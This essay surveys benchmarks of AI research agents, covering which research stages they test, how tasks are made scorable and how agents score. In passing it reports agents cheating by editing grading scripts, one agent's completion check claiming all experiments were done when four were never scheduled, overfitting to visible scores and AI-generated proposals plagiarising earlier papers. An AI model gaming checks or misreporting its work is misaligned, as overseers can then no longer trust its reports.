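# What benchmarks of AI research agents leave out of science

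## The stages of a research project and how AI agents are tested on them

An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can search, write and run code, and produce a report with little human help. Companies, universities and non-profit evaluators measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Most benchmark tasks come from the middle of a research project. People have already chosen the question, gathered the data and decided what counts as success, and the agent does the rest.

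Agents now often match or beat experts at that kind of work. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5.1 that recent models had passed the highest human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research and development, and it did not run those tests on the new model. But it also judged that Mythos 5.1 was not close to being able to replace its own research scientists and engineers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote their own papers, but the original authors rejected the agents' papers. Agents can match experts on engineering tests and still fall short as researchers because engineering is only part of a research project.

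### Eight stages and the loops between them

Researchers divide a project into stages in different ways. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) uses four: planning, implementation, execution and drawing conclusions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) also includes the literature, the manuscript and its review. A finer division has eight stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
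|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Knowledge of a field, its gaps and the means at hand | A question worth the effort |
| Reading the literature | The question | An account of what others know and which methods they used |
| Forming hypotheses | The question and that account | Candidate answers specific enough to be wrong |
| Designing experiments | Hypotheses, a budget, available data | A plan, with the results that would count against each hypothesis |
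| Running experiments | The plan, code, data, equipment | Measurements and logs |
| Interpreting results | Measurements and hypotheses | Claims, each with a stated strength |
| Writing | Claims and the evidence for them | A paper, with code and data for others to use |
| Review | The paper | A verdict and a list of objections |

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 language-model study that Wang and colleagues turned into a test task, is a small example. It examined how a model's accuracy depends on the position of relevant information in its input. One hypothesis is that position makes no difference. To test it, a researcher can place the document that contains the answer at different points among other documents and count the correct replies. The study found a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the document was at the start or end and lowest when it was in the middle. The researcher then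 has to decide whether the curve holds for language models in general or only for the models and documents in the experiment.

Few real projects go through the stages in the table in order. A null result may mean that the hypothesis is false or that the experiment was too small to show anything, and the researcher would return to a different stage in each case. A paper found late in the project may already answer the question. A reviewer may want a comparison that nobody planned. Abandoning a failing approach and returning to an earlier choice is called backtracking. Kirgis and colleagues argue that optimizing a metric cannot teach an agent when to backtrack.

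### Which stages the tests cover

Wang and colleagues note that coding and data analysis have had the most attention. SciCode tests scientific programming. MLE-Bench tests agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. PaperBench, which *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists among the coding benchmarks, tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Most tests of this sort supply the scientific goal, which according to *InquiTree* (2026) makes the agent "a technician rather than an autonomous investigator".

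Benchmarks for the early stages, such as IdeaBench, ask a model for research directions or plans, but *InquiTree* points out that the output is typically a static text. Nobody runs the experiment, so the test cannot show whether the idea was good. For the later stages, *ARE-bench* (2026) catalogues what researchers ask agents to do during analysis and writing. The requests include computing effect sizes, shortening a paper, checking its cross-references, and packaging code and data for release. Many are chores with a checkable result, but some are harder, such as verifying a paper's argument or its chain of evidence.

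Agents seem to fail most at the stages that are tested less heavily. Wang and colleagues traced agents' errors in their own test and found that most came from planning and drawing conclusions, with fewer from implementation and execution. Those agents ran on models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best models, but newer models have similar weaknesses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, assessed recent public models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), judged its November model after a biology exercise to be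 highly capable at literature review and computational analysis but poorly calibrated about what is new.

Choosing the question is the hardest stage to isolate. If an agent picks its own question and writes a weak paper, the fault may lie in the idea, the execution or both. For that reason, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took all 15 of its research directions from scientists, most of them at US national laboratories. Kirgis and colleagues also had the original authors formulate the questions. Even these two tests, which cover most of a project, start after its first stage.

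### Terms used in testing

Unlike a chatbot, a research agent decides what to do next. Ding and colleagues count a system as a research agent if it, and not a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues clearly qualify, because each had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use and full access to a virtual computer.

A *harness*, or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Both the model and the harness affect a benchmark score. OpenClaw, the main harness in that experiment, let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 delegate work to subordinate agents and keep a research log. To check whether OpenClaw had caused the poor papers, the team repeated one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the harness OpenAI built for its models, and saw nearly all the same failures.

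A *verifier* is a program or fixed procedure that scores a result automatically. The proof assistant Lean, for example, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by its rules. A verifiable task is one that a verifier can score, such as proving a stated theorem or lowering an error rate. Such tasks are convenient for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. This may be part of why progress is uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the measured acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and notes that capabilities may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

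An *anchor* is the existing result, human score or reference solution that graders compare an agent's work with. The anchor in PaperBench is a published paper, and in MLE-Bench it is the score that would have won a medal. Lee and colleagues observe that anchors exist because a human has already done the work. An agent can still beat an anchor. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports one run that beat the human reference solution on a task from a leading machine-learning conference, though agents did not do this reliably.

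An *open-ended task* has a question but no fixed method, no metric to optimize and no single right answer. One of the two questions that Kirgis and colleagues used was how the personas that language models take on are structured and how far people can control them.

Graders can still judge such work somewhat systematically with a *rubric*, a list of specific conditions that they mark as met or unmet. One condition in *Into the Unknown* is that the numbers in a paper trace back to entries in the logs.

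*Contamination* means the agent has seen the answer, in its training data or online. A model that has read about the U-shaped curve in *Lost in the Middle* could report it without reproducing it in an experiment. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores with the dates when the models' training data ended, and found no strong evidence of a systematic effect.

A *trajectory* is the full record of what an agent did in a run, including its tool calls, code, logs and drafts. In one trajectory, Lee and colleagues found that the agent relied on its own completion check, which showed 41 of 41 experiments done. But the original plan included four more experiments that were never scheduled.

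### Three ways of grading

In automatic scoring, a verifier judges the result. In RE-Bench, for example, agents and human experts attempt the same seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits, and programs compute the scores. This method costs little and is easy to repeat, so evaluators can run many tasks on many models. However, someone must be able to define success as a metric before the work starts, which is not possible for much of what the table above lists.

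In blind peer review, conference or workshop referees read the agent's paper without knowing its author. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, a system that generates whole papers, submitted three manuscripts for review at a 2025 machine-learning workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed in advance. Referees can assess open-ended research, which a verifier cannot. But papers are now cheap to generate, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. An accepted paper is then weak evidence of how often the system does good work.

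Grading by experts who know the question avoids that problem. Kirgis and colleagues do this in what they call a shadow evaluation, where an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The authors have spent months on the same question, so they can judge in detail whether the agent made progress. But such experts are few and busy, and each review takes days. The study covered only two papers.

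Lee and colleagues combined these methods by having scientists set the conditions for a successful paper in advance and using a language model to check each submission against them. That made it feasible to grade 135 submissions, none of which met every condition.

### From test scores to faster science

People often argue that because agents score well on benchmarks of research tasks, AI will speed up science. This conclusion has at least three versions, and evidence for one may give little support to the others.

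The most modest version is that individual steps get faster. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer Claude model and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further, run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment measured participants' speed on this task directly, but covered only one research step with one obvious metric. It also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how working with AI compares with working without it.

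In a bolder version, agents carry out whole projects, so a researcher hands over a question and gets back finished work to build on. High scores on single steps support this only if the agent can also do the untested steps and join all the steps together. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a new test, InnovationEval. METR drew the same distinction when it tested Mythos 5.1 before release. In findings Anthropic published, METR judged that the model was likely to speed up researchers noticeably but likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

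Another claim is that discovery itself gets faster, so that a field reaches new and well-founded results at a higher rate. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that Anthropic's new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The black-hole results are discoveries. The work on Fermat is a remarkable example of a faster step in research, since it put a theorem that mathematicians proved in the 1990s into a form that a computer can check. Neither shows that the rate of discovery has risen, which would require comparing the rate before and after.

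METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's AI research had sped up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the estimate applies to messier work.

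In a field where most progress comes from improving well-specified metrics, AI agents could speed up discovery even if none could run a project alone, because the steps they are tested on are the ones that matter there. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development progresses this way. The larger that share is, the weaker their two rejected papers are as evidence against a rapid acceleration of AI research.

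## How a research task is made scorable, and what that removes

Benchmark designers usually take finished research and turn it into a task that a program can score. This takes about seven steps, and at each one the designers make a decision that the original researchers had to make themselves.

### From a finished paper to a score

Benchmark designers start with finished research. *ResearchGym*, which asks agents to improve on the baselines in recent machine-learning papers, began with 1,387 papers that major AI conferences had singled out in 2025. It used a language model to extract facts about each one, then filtered out surveys, theory papers, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments needed a large GPU. Five of the remaining 90 were chosen by hand for objective grading and some room for creativity. An agent given one of these tasks doesn't have to decide what to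 work on. It also has an advantage over the original researchers, because a problem in a benchmark almost certainly has a solution that fits the budget.

Next, the designers set the research question. One of the five papers is about tokenization, the splitting of text into the units that a language model reads, in materials science. The agent's task is to raise F1 scores, which penalize both missed items and false alarms, on 12 sub-tasks. The task description includes a results table with blanks for the agent's method. The original researchers had to suspect that tokenization was a weak point and work out which comparisons would convince a reader. The agent doesn't have to do either, because the task description specifies both the problem and the comparisons.

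Then the designers supply data and code. Each ResearchGym task comes with datasets, working baselines and the paper's evaluation scripts in a software environment the team has already tested. This is sensible, since a failure caused by a missing library is little evidence of an agent's research ability. But in an ordinary project, researchers have to find or collect data, judge whether the data suit the question, and get other people's methods to run.

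Some designers also limit which code the agent may change. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks, each on one component of a machine-learning system, such as its architecture or training objective. In each task, the editable region is just wide enough to express every established strong method for the problem. The designers have therefore decided where in the system an improvement should come from, which excludes ideas that need changes elsewhere.

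When a benchmark sets the metric, the agent no longer has to decide what evidence would answer the question. ResearchGym reuses each paper's own metrics. Lyu and colleagues had to combine metrics with different units, so they convert each one to a scale on which the worst human baseline gets 0 and the best gets 0.5. If the worst baseline classifies 80% of images correctly, the best 90%, and the maximum is 100%, the scale is linear and an agent that reaches 95% gets 0.75. Each task also has at least three settings, such as different datasets, and the task score is the geometric mean across them. With two settings, a method that scores 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other would get 0.4, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. Researchers could disagree about how much to penalize a method that works in some settings but not others, but here the formula determines the penalty.

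Benchmark designers must also hide the answer from the agent. The ResearchGym team deleted the original method from each paper's code and checked by hand for leftover hints. The team also temporarily restored the method to confirm that it still produced roughly the published scores. Lyu and colleagues turned off web search in their main experiments and gave agents the code of the strongest methods the researchers could reproduce. These precautions make copying harder, but they also mean the agent doesn't have to find out what other people have tried.

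Benchmark designers may also need to hide some of the test data. Bespoke Labs, which makes the AutoResearchExam benchmark, warns that standard tests of automated research may not distinguish progress from overfitting to the validation scores an agent can see. Lyu and colleagues observed such overfitting when they let an evolutionary search program see only two of a task's three settings. Its scores held steady or rose in those two settings but fell in the hidden one.

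The benchmark then sets a budget. The tokenization task allows 12 hours and $10 of model use, and the main MLS-Bench experiments allow 20 actions, at most three of them test runs. Without a preset limit, a researcher has to judge how long to spend on an idea and whether a small pilot experiment would be informative. The size of the limit also affects the score. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *InnovatorBench* that agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results on 20 language-model research tasks, so a short limit would have understated what the agents could do.

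Lyu and colleagues gave agents back part of the budgeting decision on five tasks in pretraining, the initial training of a language model. Agents normally get three full-size runs on these tasks. In the new version, they could divide the computing power of two of those runs among up to 20 tests, which could use smaller models or less data. This gave agents strictly more choice, but of the five models, only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. Claude Opus 4.6 used much of its budget and did worse than in the original version.

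Finally, a program computes the score. In ResearchGym, it divides the agent's result by the original paper's, so 1.0 means the two are equal. A separate AI agent checks the logs for cheating, such as edits to the grading script. The score does not depend on whether the agent can explain why its method works or how far it would generalize the result. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) object in *FML-bench* that benchmarks which score mainly final performance and cost overlook the research process. They added a measure of how much an agent's proposals vary from one iteration to the next, which can show that the agent explored widely but not whether it explored sensibly.

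### Three tasks made from dropout

Dropout is a training technique that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto introduced in 2012. Large neural networks tend to overfit, meaning they fit quirks of their training examples and do worse on new ones. Averaging the predictions of many networks helps, but training them all takes a lot of computation. With dropout, a random half of the network's hidden units switch off for each training example. At test time all the units are on, with their outgoing weights halved to compensate. In effect, each example trains a different, thinner network, and the final network approximates an average of them. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, dropout cut an ordinary network's errors from 160 to about 130, and to about 110 when a random fifth of the pixels also dropped out during training.

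A benchmark designer could turn this work into a reproduction task by giving an agent the original code and the digits and asking for the number of test errors. The agent would have to install old software, find the right script, run it and read the output correctly, but it could do this without knowing what dropout is.

If the task were to rebuild the work from the paper, the designer would give the agent the paper without the code. The agent would have to write its own version, and a grader could use a rubric to check whether different units switch off for each example, whether the weights shrink at test time, and whether the agent also trained a network without dropout and got about the right difference in errors. Working without the code is harder because papers leave out details that an implementation needs. But the agent still gets the hypothesis, the experiments and the conclusion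 from the paper.

In a beat-the-baseline task, the designer would withhold dropout. The agent would start with a network that overfits and working code for older remedies, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights. It could edit only the part of the code that limits overfitting, and its network would have to make fewer test errors than one using the best older remedy. An agent whose training data never mentioned dropout could invent it here. But today's language models have all been trained on text about dropout, so designers need recent papers for tasks of this type.

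In all three tasks, a person has already identified a problem worth solving. Someone who wanted better image recognition in 2012 could have collected more data, designed a new architecture or trained the network on unlabeled images first. Hinton's group had to judge that it was worth looking for a substitute for averaging many networks that needed less computation, without knowing whether one existed. Even the beat-the-baseline task directs the agent to overfitting and implies that a better remedy exists.

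The count of digit errors also leaves out much of what made dropout important. Hinton and colleagues showed that it helped in speech and object recognition too, and they proposed that it works because a unit can't rely on particular other units if those may be switched off. A trick that worked only on handwritten digits, for no known reason, would get the same score with the same number of errors.

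### The main benchmarks and their scores

In CORE-Bench, agents get the code and data of published computational studies and have to reproduce the results. *ResearchGym* lists a time limit of two hours and a cost of about $4 for a CORE-Bench task, compared with 12 hours and about $466 for PaperBench, which has agents rebuild 20 papers.

In the other main benchmarks, agents try to improve a score. MLE-bench (2024) awards medals according to how an agent's entry would have placed in past Kaggle contests, and it includes checks for rule-breaking and plagiarism. PostTrainBench gives an agent a small language model and a fixed amount of time to improve it through further training. It scores the result on question-answering tests and compares it with the version that the model's developer trained to follow instructions. The agent can decide how to train the model but not what the model should get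 better at.

*RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, consists of seven hand-written engineering tasks. One is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU, and another is to repair a damaged part of a language model. Each participant, human or AI, gets a working but weak starting solution, one to six high-end GPUs, and a way to check the score at any time.

The agents in the original 2024 results ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind today's models. The 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and 24% of these matched or beat the designers' own strong solutions. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

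MLS-Bench is closest to research, because agents have to improve a method and show that the improvement holds in several settings. On its 100-point scale, the best human methods average 42.6. In early 2026 the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, up from 28.1 on its first attempts, so it gained a lot from feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 34.9 and GPT-5.4 reached 27.8.

Agents beat the human methods in some areas despite their lower averages. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 on optimization and theory, where the human methods scored 41.3, and also led in robotics. But experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines they had been shown and presented the combination as new. All these models are well behind the best current ones, so the gap in the average may have closed since.

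Newer tests of the same kind are still difficult for recent models. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks that scientists drew from their own work, and Claude Opus 5 got the best score on its first version, 30%. In December 2026, Meta's research group FAIR and four universities released Mini-Frontier-Lab, which divides the work of a language-model laboratory into 29 tasks, from pretraining to serving a finished assistant. *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agent, running on Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard of human experts in 3.4% of its attempts. So agents can still fail at the remaining work even when people have chosen the problem and the measure of success.

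### Giving decisions back to the agent

Several recent benchmarks let the agent make some of these decisions. ResearchGym lets it choose the method. Unlike in PaperBench, the agent doesn't see the original solution and has to come up with its own hypotheses. In early 2026 an agent running on GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times and beat the baselines in one of the 15 runs. On average it completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks. The team saw the agent become overconfident in weak hypotheses, manage its time poorly and struggle to coordinate parallel experiments.

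The one successful run was on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series, and the agent also beat the human solution that the team had withheld. That run alone would have made a very impressive demonstration, but the agent failed in the other 14. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

FrontierML, which the start-up Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, also leaves the experiments and the measures of progress to the agent. For each of the 25 problems, the agent gets 12 hours in a virtual laboratory with powerful GPUs, collections of papers and datasets, and tools for generating synthetic data. One problem is to find a way to pretrain language models without backpropagation, the standard method of working out how to adjust a network's weights. A hidden evaluation scores the final model or method, so the agent has to invent its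 own tests and decide how far to trust them.

According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 did best of the five models tested, with an average normalized score of 0.523. None of the five reached the level that Synthetic Sciences defines as high performance on any problem. A low score is harder to interpret here than on MLS-Bench. The agent may have had a poor idea, or it may have dropped a good one because its own metric was misleading.

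*MLR-Bench* gives the agent even more freedom. It starts from 201 topics taken from machine-learning workshops, and the agent generates an idea, writes a proposal, runs experiments and produces a paper. No program can score such open-ended work, so language models review it with rubrics.

The table below shows which stages of a research project each benchmark covers. It extends a comparison in *InquiTree* to more benchmarks. "Supplied" means people have done the stage and the agent receives the result. "Tested" means the agent has to do the stage and its performance affects the score. "Absent" means the stage plays no part.

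| Benchmark | Question | Hypothesis or method | Experiment design | Running experiments | Interpreting results | Written paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | supplied | supplied | supplied | tested | absent | absent |
| PaperBench | supplied | supplied | supplied | tested | tested | absent |
| MLE-bench | supplied | partly tested | supplied | tested | tested | absent |
| RE-Bench | supplied | partly tested | supplied | tested | tested | absent |
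| PostTrainBench | supplied | partly tested | supplied | tested | tested | absent |
| MLS-Bench | supplied | tested | supplied | tested | tested | absent |
| ResearchGym | supplied | tested | supplied | tested | tested | absent |
| FrontierML | supplied | tested | tested | tested | tested | absent |
| MLR-Bench | tested within a topic | tested | tested | tested | tested | tested |

"Partly tested" marks benchmarks where an agent can do well by applying known techniques skillfully. The ratings in the column for interpreting results are generous, because in most of these benchmarks interpretation means reading a score and deciding what to try next, and nobody grades a claim about what the result means. Separate benchmarks, such as AstaBench and IdeaBench, test how well agents read the literature and generate ideas.

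Only MLR-Bench lets the agent choose its question, and even there people choose the topic. Some new projects set larger tasks but still leave out the earlier stages of research. OpenRSI is turning large model-development projects into tasks with fixed verifiers and comparing agents with the human recipe they start from. One run of its sample pretraining task uses 18,432 H100 GPU-hours, about 26 times the total for all 140 tasks in MLS-Bench. A task of that size tests whether an agent can manage a large project, but people still choose the goal.

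### The case for narrow tasks

Designers have good reasons to settle so much in advance. Kirgis and colleagues, whose own experiment was about open-ended research, acknowledge that automatic scoring makes a test objective, repeatable and easy to scale. ResearchGym does not use language models as judges because superficial novelty can fool them and their verdicts correlate poorly with how ideas perform when tested. Human experts are more reliable but slow.

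Low cost matters because an agent's results on the same task can vary widely between runs. A ResearchGym run costs $10 to $20, so the team could afford to repeat every task. With one run per task, the team could easily have missed the agent's only success, or seen it and put the success rate at one in five, three times too high. Open-ended tests are too expensive to repeat that often, so it is harder to tell whether their results are typical.

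Tight restrictions also let researchers tell why a score went up. In tasks where agents could change a model's size, Lyu and colleagues removed the size limit. Some agents then submitted larger models, and a few of these beat the best human method even though the agents had not found a better one. Those results would have counted as discoveries in a benchmark without the limit. The team also let agents edit more of the code. This didn't help the agents, which often made irrelevant changes that lowered their scores. A good or bad result is much harder to trace to one cause in a test that covers a whole project.

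For some purposes, the missing stages don't matter. The goal behind Terminal-Bench-Science is for agents to take over demanding, time-consuming workflows so that scientists can spend more time on work such as defining research questions. A test of that kind of assistant doesn't need to include choosing the question. The omission becomes a problem only when people use the scores to argue that agents can replace researchers. So far, tests that leave more to the agent give that argument little support. In *Into the Unknown*, for example, none of the agents' papers met all the conditions scientists had set.

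Narrow tasks also let researchers compare agents directly with people, which was the main purpose of RE-Bench. Wijk and colleagues reason that if agents do much worse than human experts with the same resources and conditions, they probably can't automate those experts' research. A high score is weaker evidence for automation than a low score is against it because, Wijk and colleagues note, their tasks are smaller than real research engineering and have clearer objectives and faster feedback.

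## Literature review

Researchers use the literature in at least six ways. A team planning the *Lost in the Middle* experiment, for example, would first find earlier work on how language models handle long inputs. It would judge how reliable those studies were, perhaps discounting one that tried a single model, and combine the rest into an account of what the field knows. It would check that nobody had already measured how accuracy depends on where the relevant information is in the input, and look for what earlier studies had missed. Once the results showed a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest for information at the start and end of the input, the team might return to the literature and change its next experiment, since psychologists have long known that people remember the start and end of a list best.

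Most tests cover finding papers and combining them, because designers can grade both against something that already exists, such as a published review.

### Finding papers

Designers need a list of the relevant papers to test an agent's search. They can then compute recall, the share of the relevant papers that the agent finds, and precision, the share of the papers it returns that are relevant. Suppose 40 papers are relevant and an agent returns 50, 30 of them on the list. Its recall is 30/40, or 75%, and its precision is 30/50, or 60%. An agent could get perfect recall by returning every paper in the database, so the two measures need to be read together.

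McGuire (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested whether AI tools could find the 102 articles covered by a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. The best tool found 42 (41% recall), and five tools together found 57. With access to an institution's library, OpenAI's Codex improved from 42 articles to 82, and Anthropic's Claude Code from 15 to 79. So these two tools had apparently missed most of the articles because they couldn't access them, not because they couldn't recognize them as relevant.

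The tools were worse at telling important articles from marginal ones. McGuire gave three of them all 102 articles and asked them to pick out those that discussed the Spanish plume substantially. All three found the 18 that did, but they also included 40% to 79% of the 84 that mentioned it only in passing. Precision was therefore only about 21% to 35%, and a researcher relying on these selections would have had to read 52 to 84 articles to find the 18 that mattered.

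A published review is an imperfect standard for scoring an agent, since it may omit relevant papers and the agent gets no credit for finding them. Still, low recall is a serious problem when a conclusion depends on having all the evidence, as in a review of medical trials. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects findings on AI-assisted academic search, reports that the research assistant Elicit has had higher precision but lower recall than the searches behind completed reviews. Elicit's results also varied when people repeated the same search.

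### AstaBench's literature tasks

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 2,400 problems in 11 benchmarks, five of them on the literature. Most of the team works at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that also builds research agents. In one of the five literature benchmarks, agents find computer-science papers that fit a description. Two others use the same kind of biology question. Agents answer it as multiple choice in one, and in the other they rank papers by how likely they are to contain the answer. In the fourth, agents write long answers with citations, and in the fifth they build tables that compare a given set of papers.

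AstaBench provides standard search tools over one large collection of papers, limited to those that appeared before a set date. This lets evaluators compare agents' skill separately from their journal access, but it also removes the access problem that made such a difference in McGuire's test.

A language model grades each long answer with a rubric for precision, coverage of the relevant points and citations that support the claims. The specialized tools Elicit, SciSpace Deep Review and Ai2's own Asta Scholar QA scored about 85%, and they led mainly because of their citation scores. Other commercial systems did no better than a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools.

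The table task was much harder, although agents didn't have to search for the papers. The best systems recovered only about 43% of the reference tables' content. The results below compare these two literature tasks with other parts of AstaBench.

| Task | Test problems | Best result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers with citations | 100 | about 85% |
| Tables comparing papers | 100 | about 43% recall |
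| Running experiments from machine-learning papers | 45 | 41% |
| Finding and verifying hypotheses in datasets | 239 | 34% |
| Whole projects: average share of steps completed | 80 | about 70% |
| Whole projects: share with every step completed | 80 | 5% |

The contrast between 85% and 5% exaggerates how much better agents are at literature work. A project in AstaBench has about ten steps. If an agent has an independent 70% chance of completing each step, it completes all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The 85% is an average that gives credit for partly correct answers, so it is more comparable to the 70% for a single step.

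All these scores come from 2025, when the agents ran on models such as GPT-5 and o3, and current models would probably do better. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still gave the best overall AstaBench score as about 0.53 out of 1. It also describes PaperArena, a benchmark where agents answer research questions that need evidence from several papers. The best agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 38.8% right, while experts with PhDs got 83.5%.

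Small changes to a task can also affect the ranking. *AstaBench* (2025), the blog post that introduced Ai2's benchmark, says in an October 2025 update that Ai2 revised the search instructions to reflect the scoring criteria more fairly. General-purpose agents then did better at finding papers, though their costs roughly doubled. Ai2's specialized search agent stayed ahead, but part of its original lead had come from how the instructions described the task.

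### Grading long reports

Deep research systems search for sources and write long reports with citations. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Liu, 2026) describes a system in which several agents explore sources and plan the report, others research and draft the sections in parallel, and a final review directs revisions. The system scored 55.25 on DeepResearchBench, 51.35 on DeepResearchBench II and 79.83 on ResearchRubrics. The same system can look mediocre or strong depending on the test, and overall scores like these don't measure what share of a report's claims is true.

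*Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) presents ClaimProbe, an audit that splits a report into separate claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. It measures how often a report contains fabricated claims, credits a claim to the wrong source or omits a necessary fact. Strong systems omitted key evidence and misattributed claims even when their rubric scores stayed stable.

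Wu then replaced only the last stage of three existing systems, which writes the report, with ClaimWriter, which first extracts facts from the sources and then drafts each section from claims linked to them. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and the reports included 1.2 to 1.7 times as many of the necessary facts, but overall quality scores stayed about the same. A high score on such a measure is therefore weak evidence that a report is faithful to its sources.

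Two specialists in McGuire's study found similar problems when they graded three tools' syntheses of the Spanish plume articles without knowing which tool had written which. The syntheses were largely accurate, but they offered limited insight and sometimes contained unsupported claims, misquotations and exaggerated statements of consensus. Wiggers (2026), in *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta*, warns that a model can also broaden a study's conclusions beyond what its evidence supports. These errors are easy to miss because the citation leads to a real paper on the right subject.

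An alternative to rubrics is to let researchers choose the answers they prefer. Ai2's *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers with citations to scientific questions, and its interactive version ran until July 2026. Voters can reward insight that a rubric's author didn't anticipate, but they would have to open the sources to notice a misattributed claim.

Even a report that describes every source correctly may rely on bad studies. A citation rubric checks whether the source supports the claim, but a flawed paper can support a false claim. Medical reviewers therefore assess each study's risk of bias, for example by checking whether a trial assigned patients at random. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, general-purpose language models have not been shown to make such judgments reliably on their own. Combining human and model judgments may help with simple checklists,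 but the benefit falls sharply when the assessment depends on complex context.

### Why tests of discovery restrict reading

An agent asked to rediscover a published result could look it up instead. Wang and colleagues withhold the design and conclusions of the papers their tasks are based on, but an agent with unrestricted search could find many such papers from the question alone.

The simplest precaution is to turn off or restrict web search, as in MLS-Bench, InnovationEval and EurekaBench (a test of scientific discovery). *The Singularity Gate* also has models predict the content of surprising scientific findings that appeared after the models' training data ended. With search disabled, models can neither look up the findings nor recall them from training.

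If designers block only the source paper, the agent can often still find its results in later papers and blog posts. A date limit like AstaBench's is more thorough. Designers could set it just before a discovery and let the agent read everything published earlier. This works only if the model's training data also ends before the discovery, because a search filter can't remove what the model has already learned.

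Some restriction on access to the literature is necessary, but an agent with no access can't look up how another field solved a similar problem or learn that the method it is about to try has already failed. Its score may understate what it could do with access. The score may also overstate its ability, because the benchmark doesn't penalize an agent that would have missed an earlier experiment and wasted a week repeating it.

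AstaBench tests reading and experiments mostly in separate tasks. Agents get search tools for the literature tasks. For whole projects, which start from an idea and end with code and a written report, the standard tool is a notebook for running code. An agent could do well at both kinds of task without showing that it can use a paper it has found to design a better experiment.

A shadow evaluation largely avoids this conflict. Because the paper behind the question is unpublished, agents can read widely without finding its answer.

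### Checking that an idea is new

A researcher who claims that an idea is new has to show that it is missing from the literature. A single overlooked paper can disprove the claim, and that paper may describe the same method in different words. None of AstaBench's five literature benchmarks tests whether an agent can establish novelty, although an autonomous agent has to do this before it can claim a discovery.

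Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had 13 experts look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. Thirty-six were proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the study, on 12 language processing topics chosen to match the experts' knowledge. The other 14 were showcase examples from earlier projects: four proposals from a study by Si and colleagues, and ten papers by the first version of AI Scientist.

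The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that its method matched those of one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 meant that a significant portion was taken from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi counted both as plagiarism. They emailed the apparent sources' authors to check every score of 4 or 5, and adjusted the scores based on the replies.

The source authors confirmed 12 cases of plagiarism, or 24% of the documents. Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the source authors in another six cases, and including those raises the share to 36%. In six more, the source authors replied and the score fell to 3 or 2. Experts told to look for plagiarism therefore sometimes saw it where the source authors did not, so the confirmed 24% is the safer figure.

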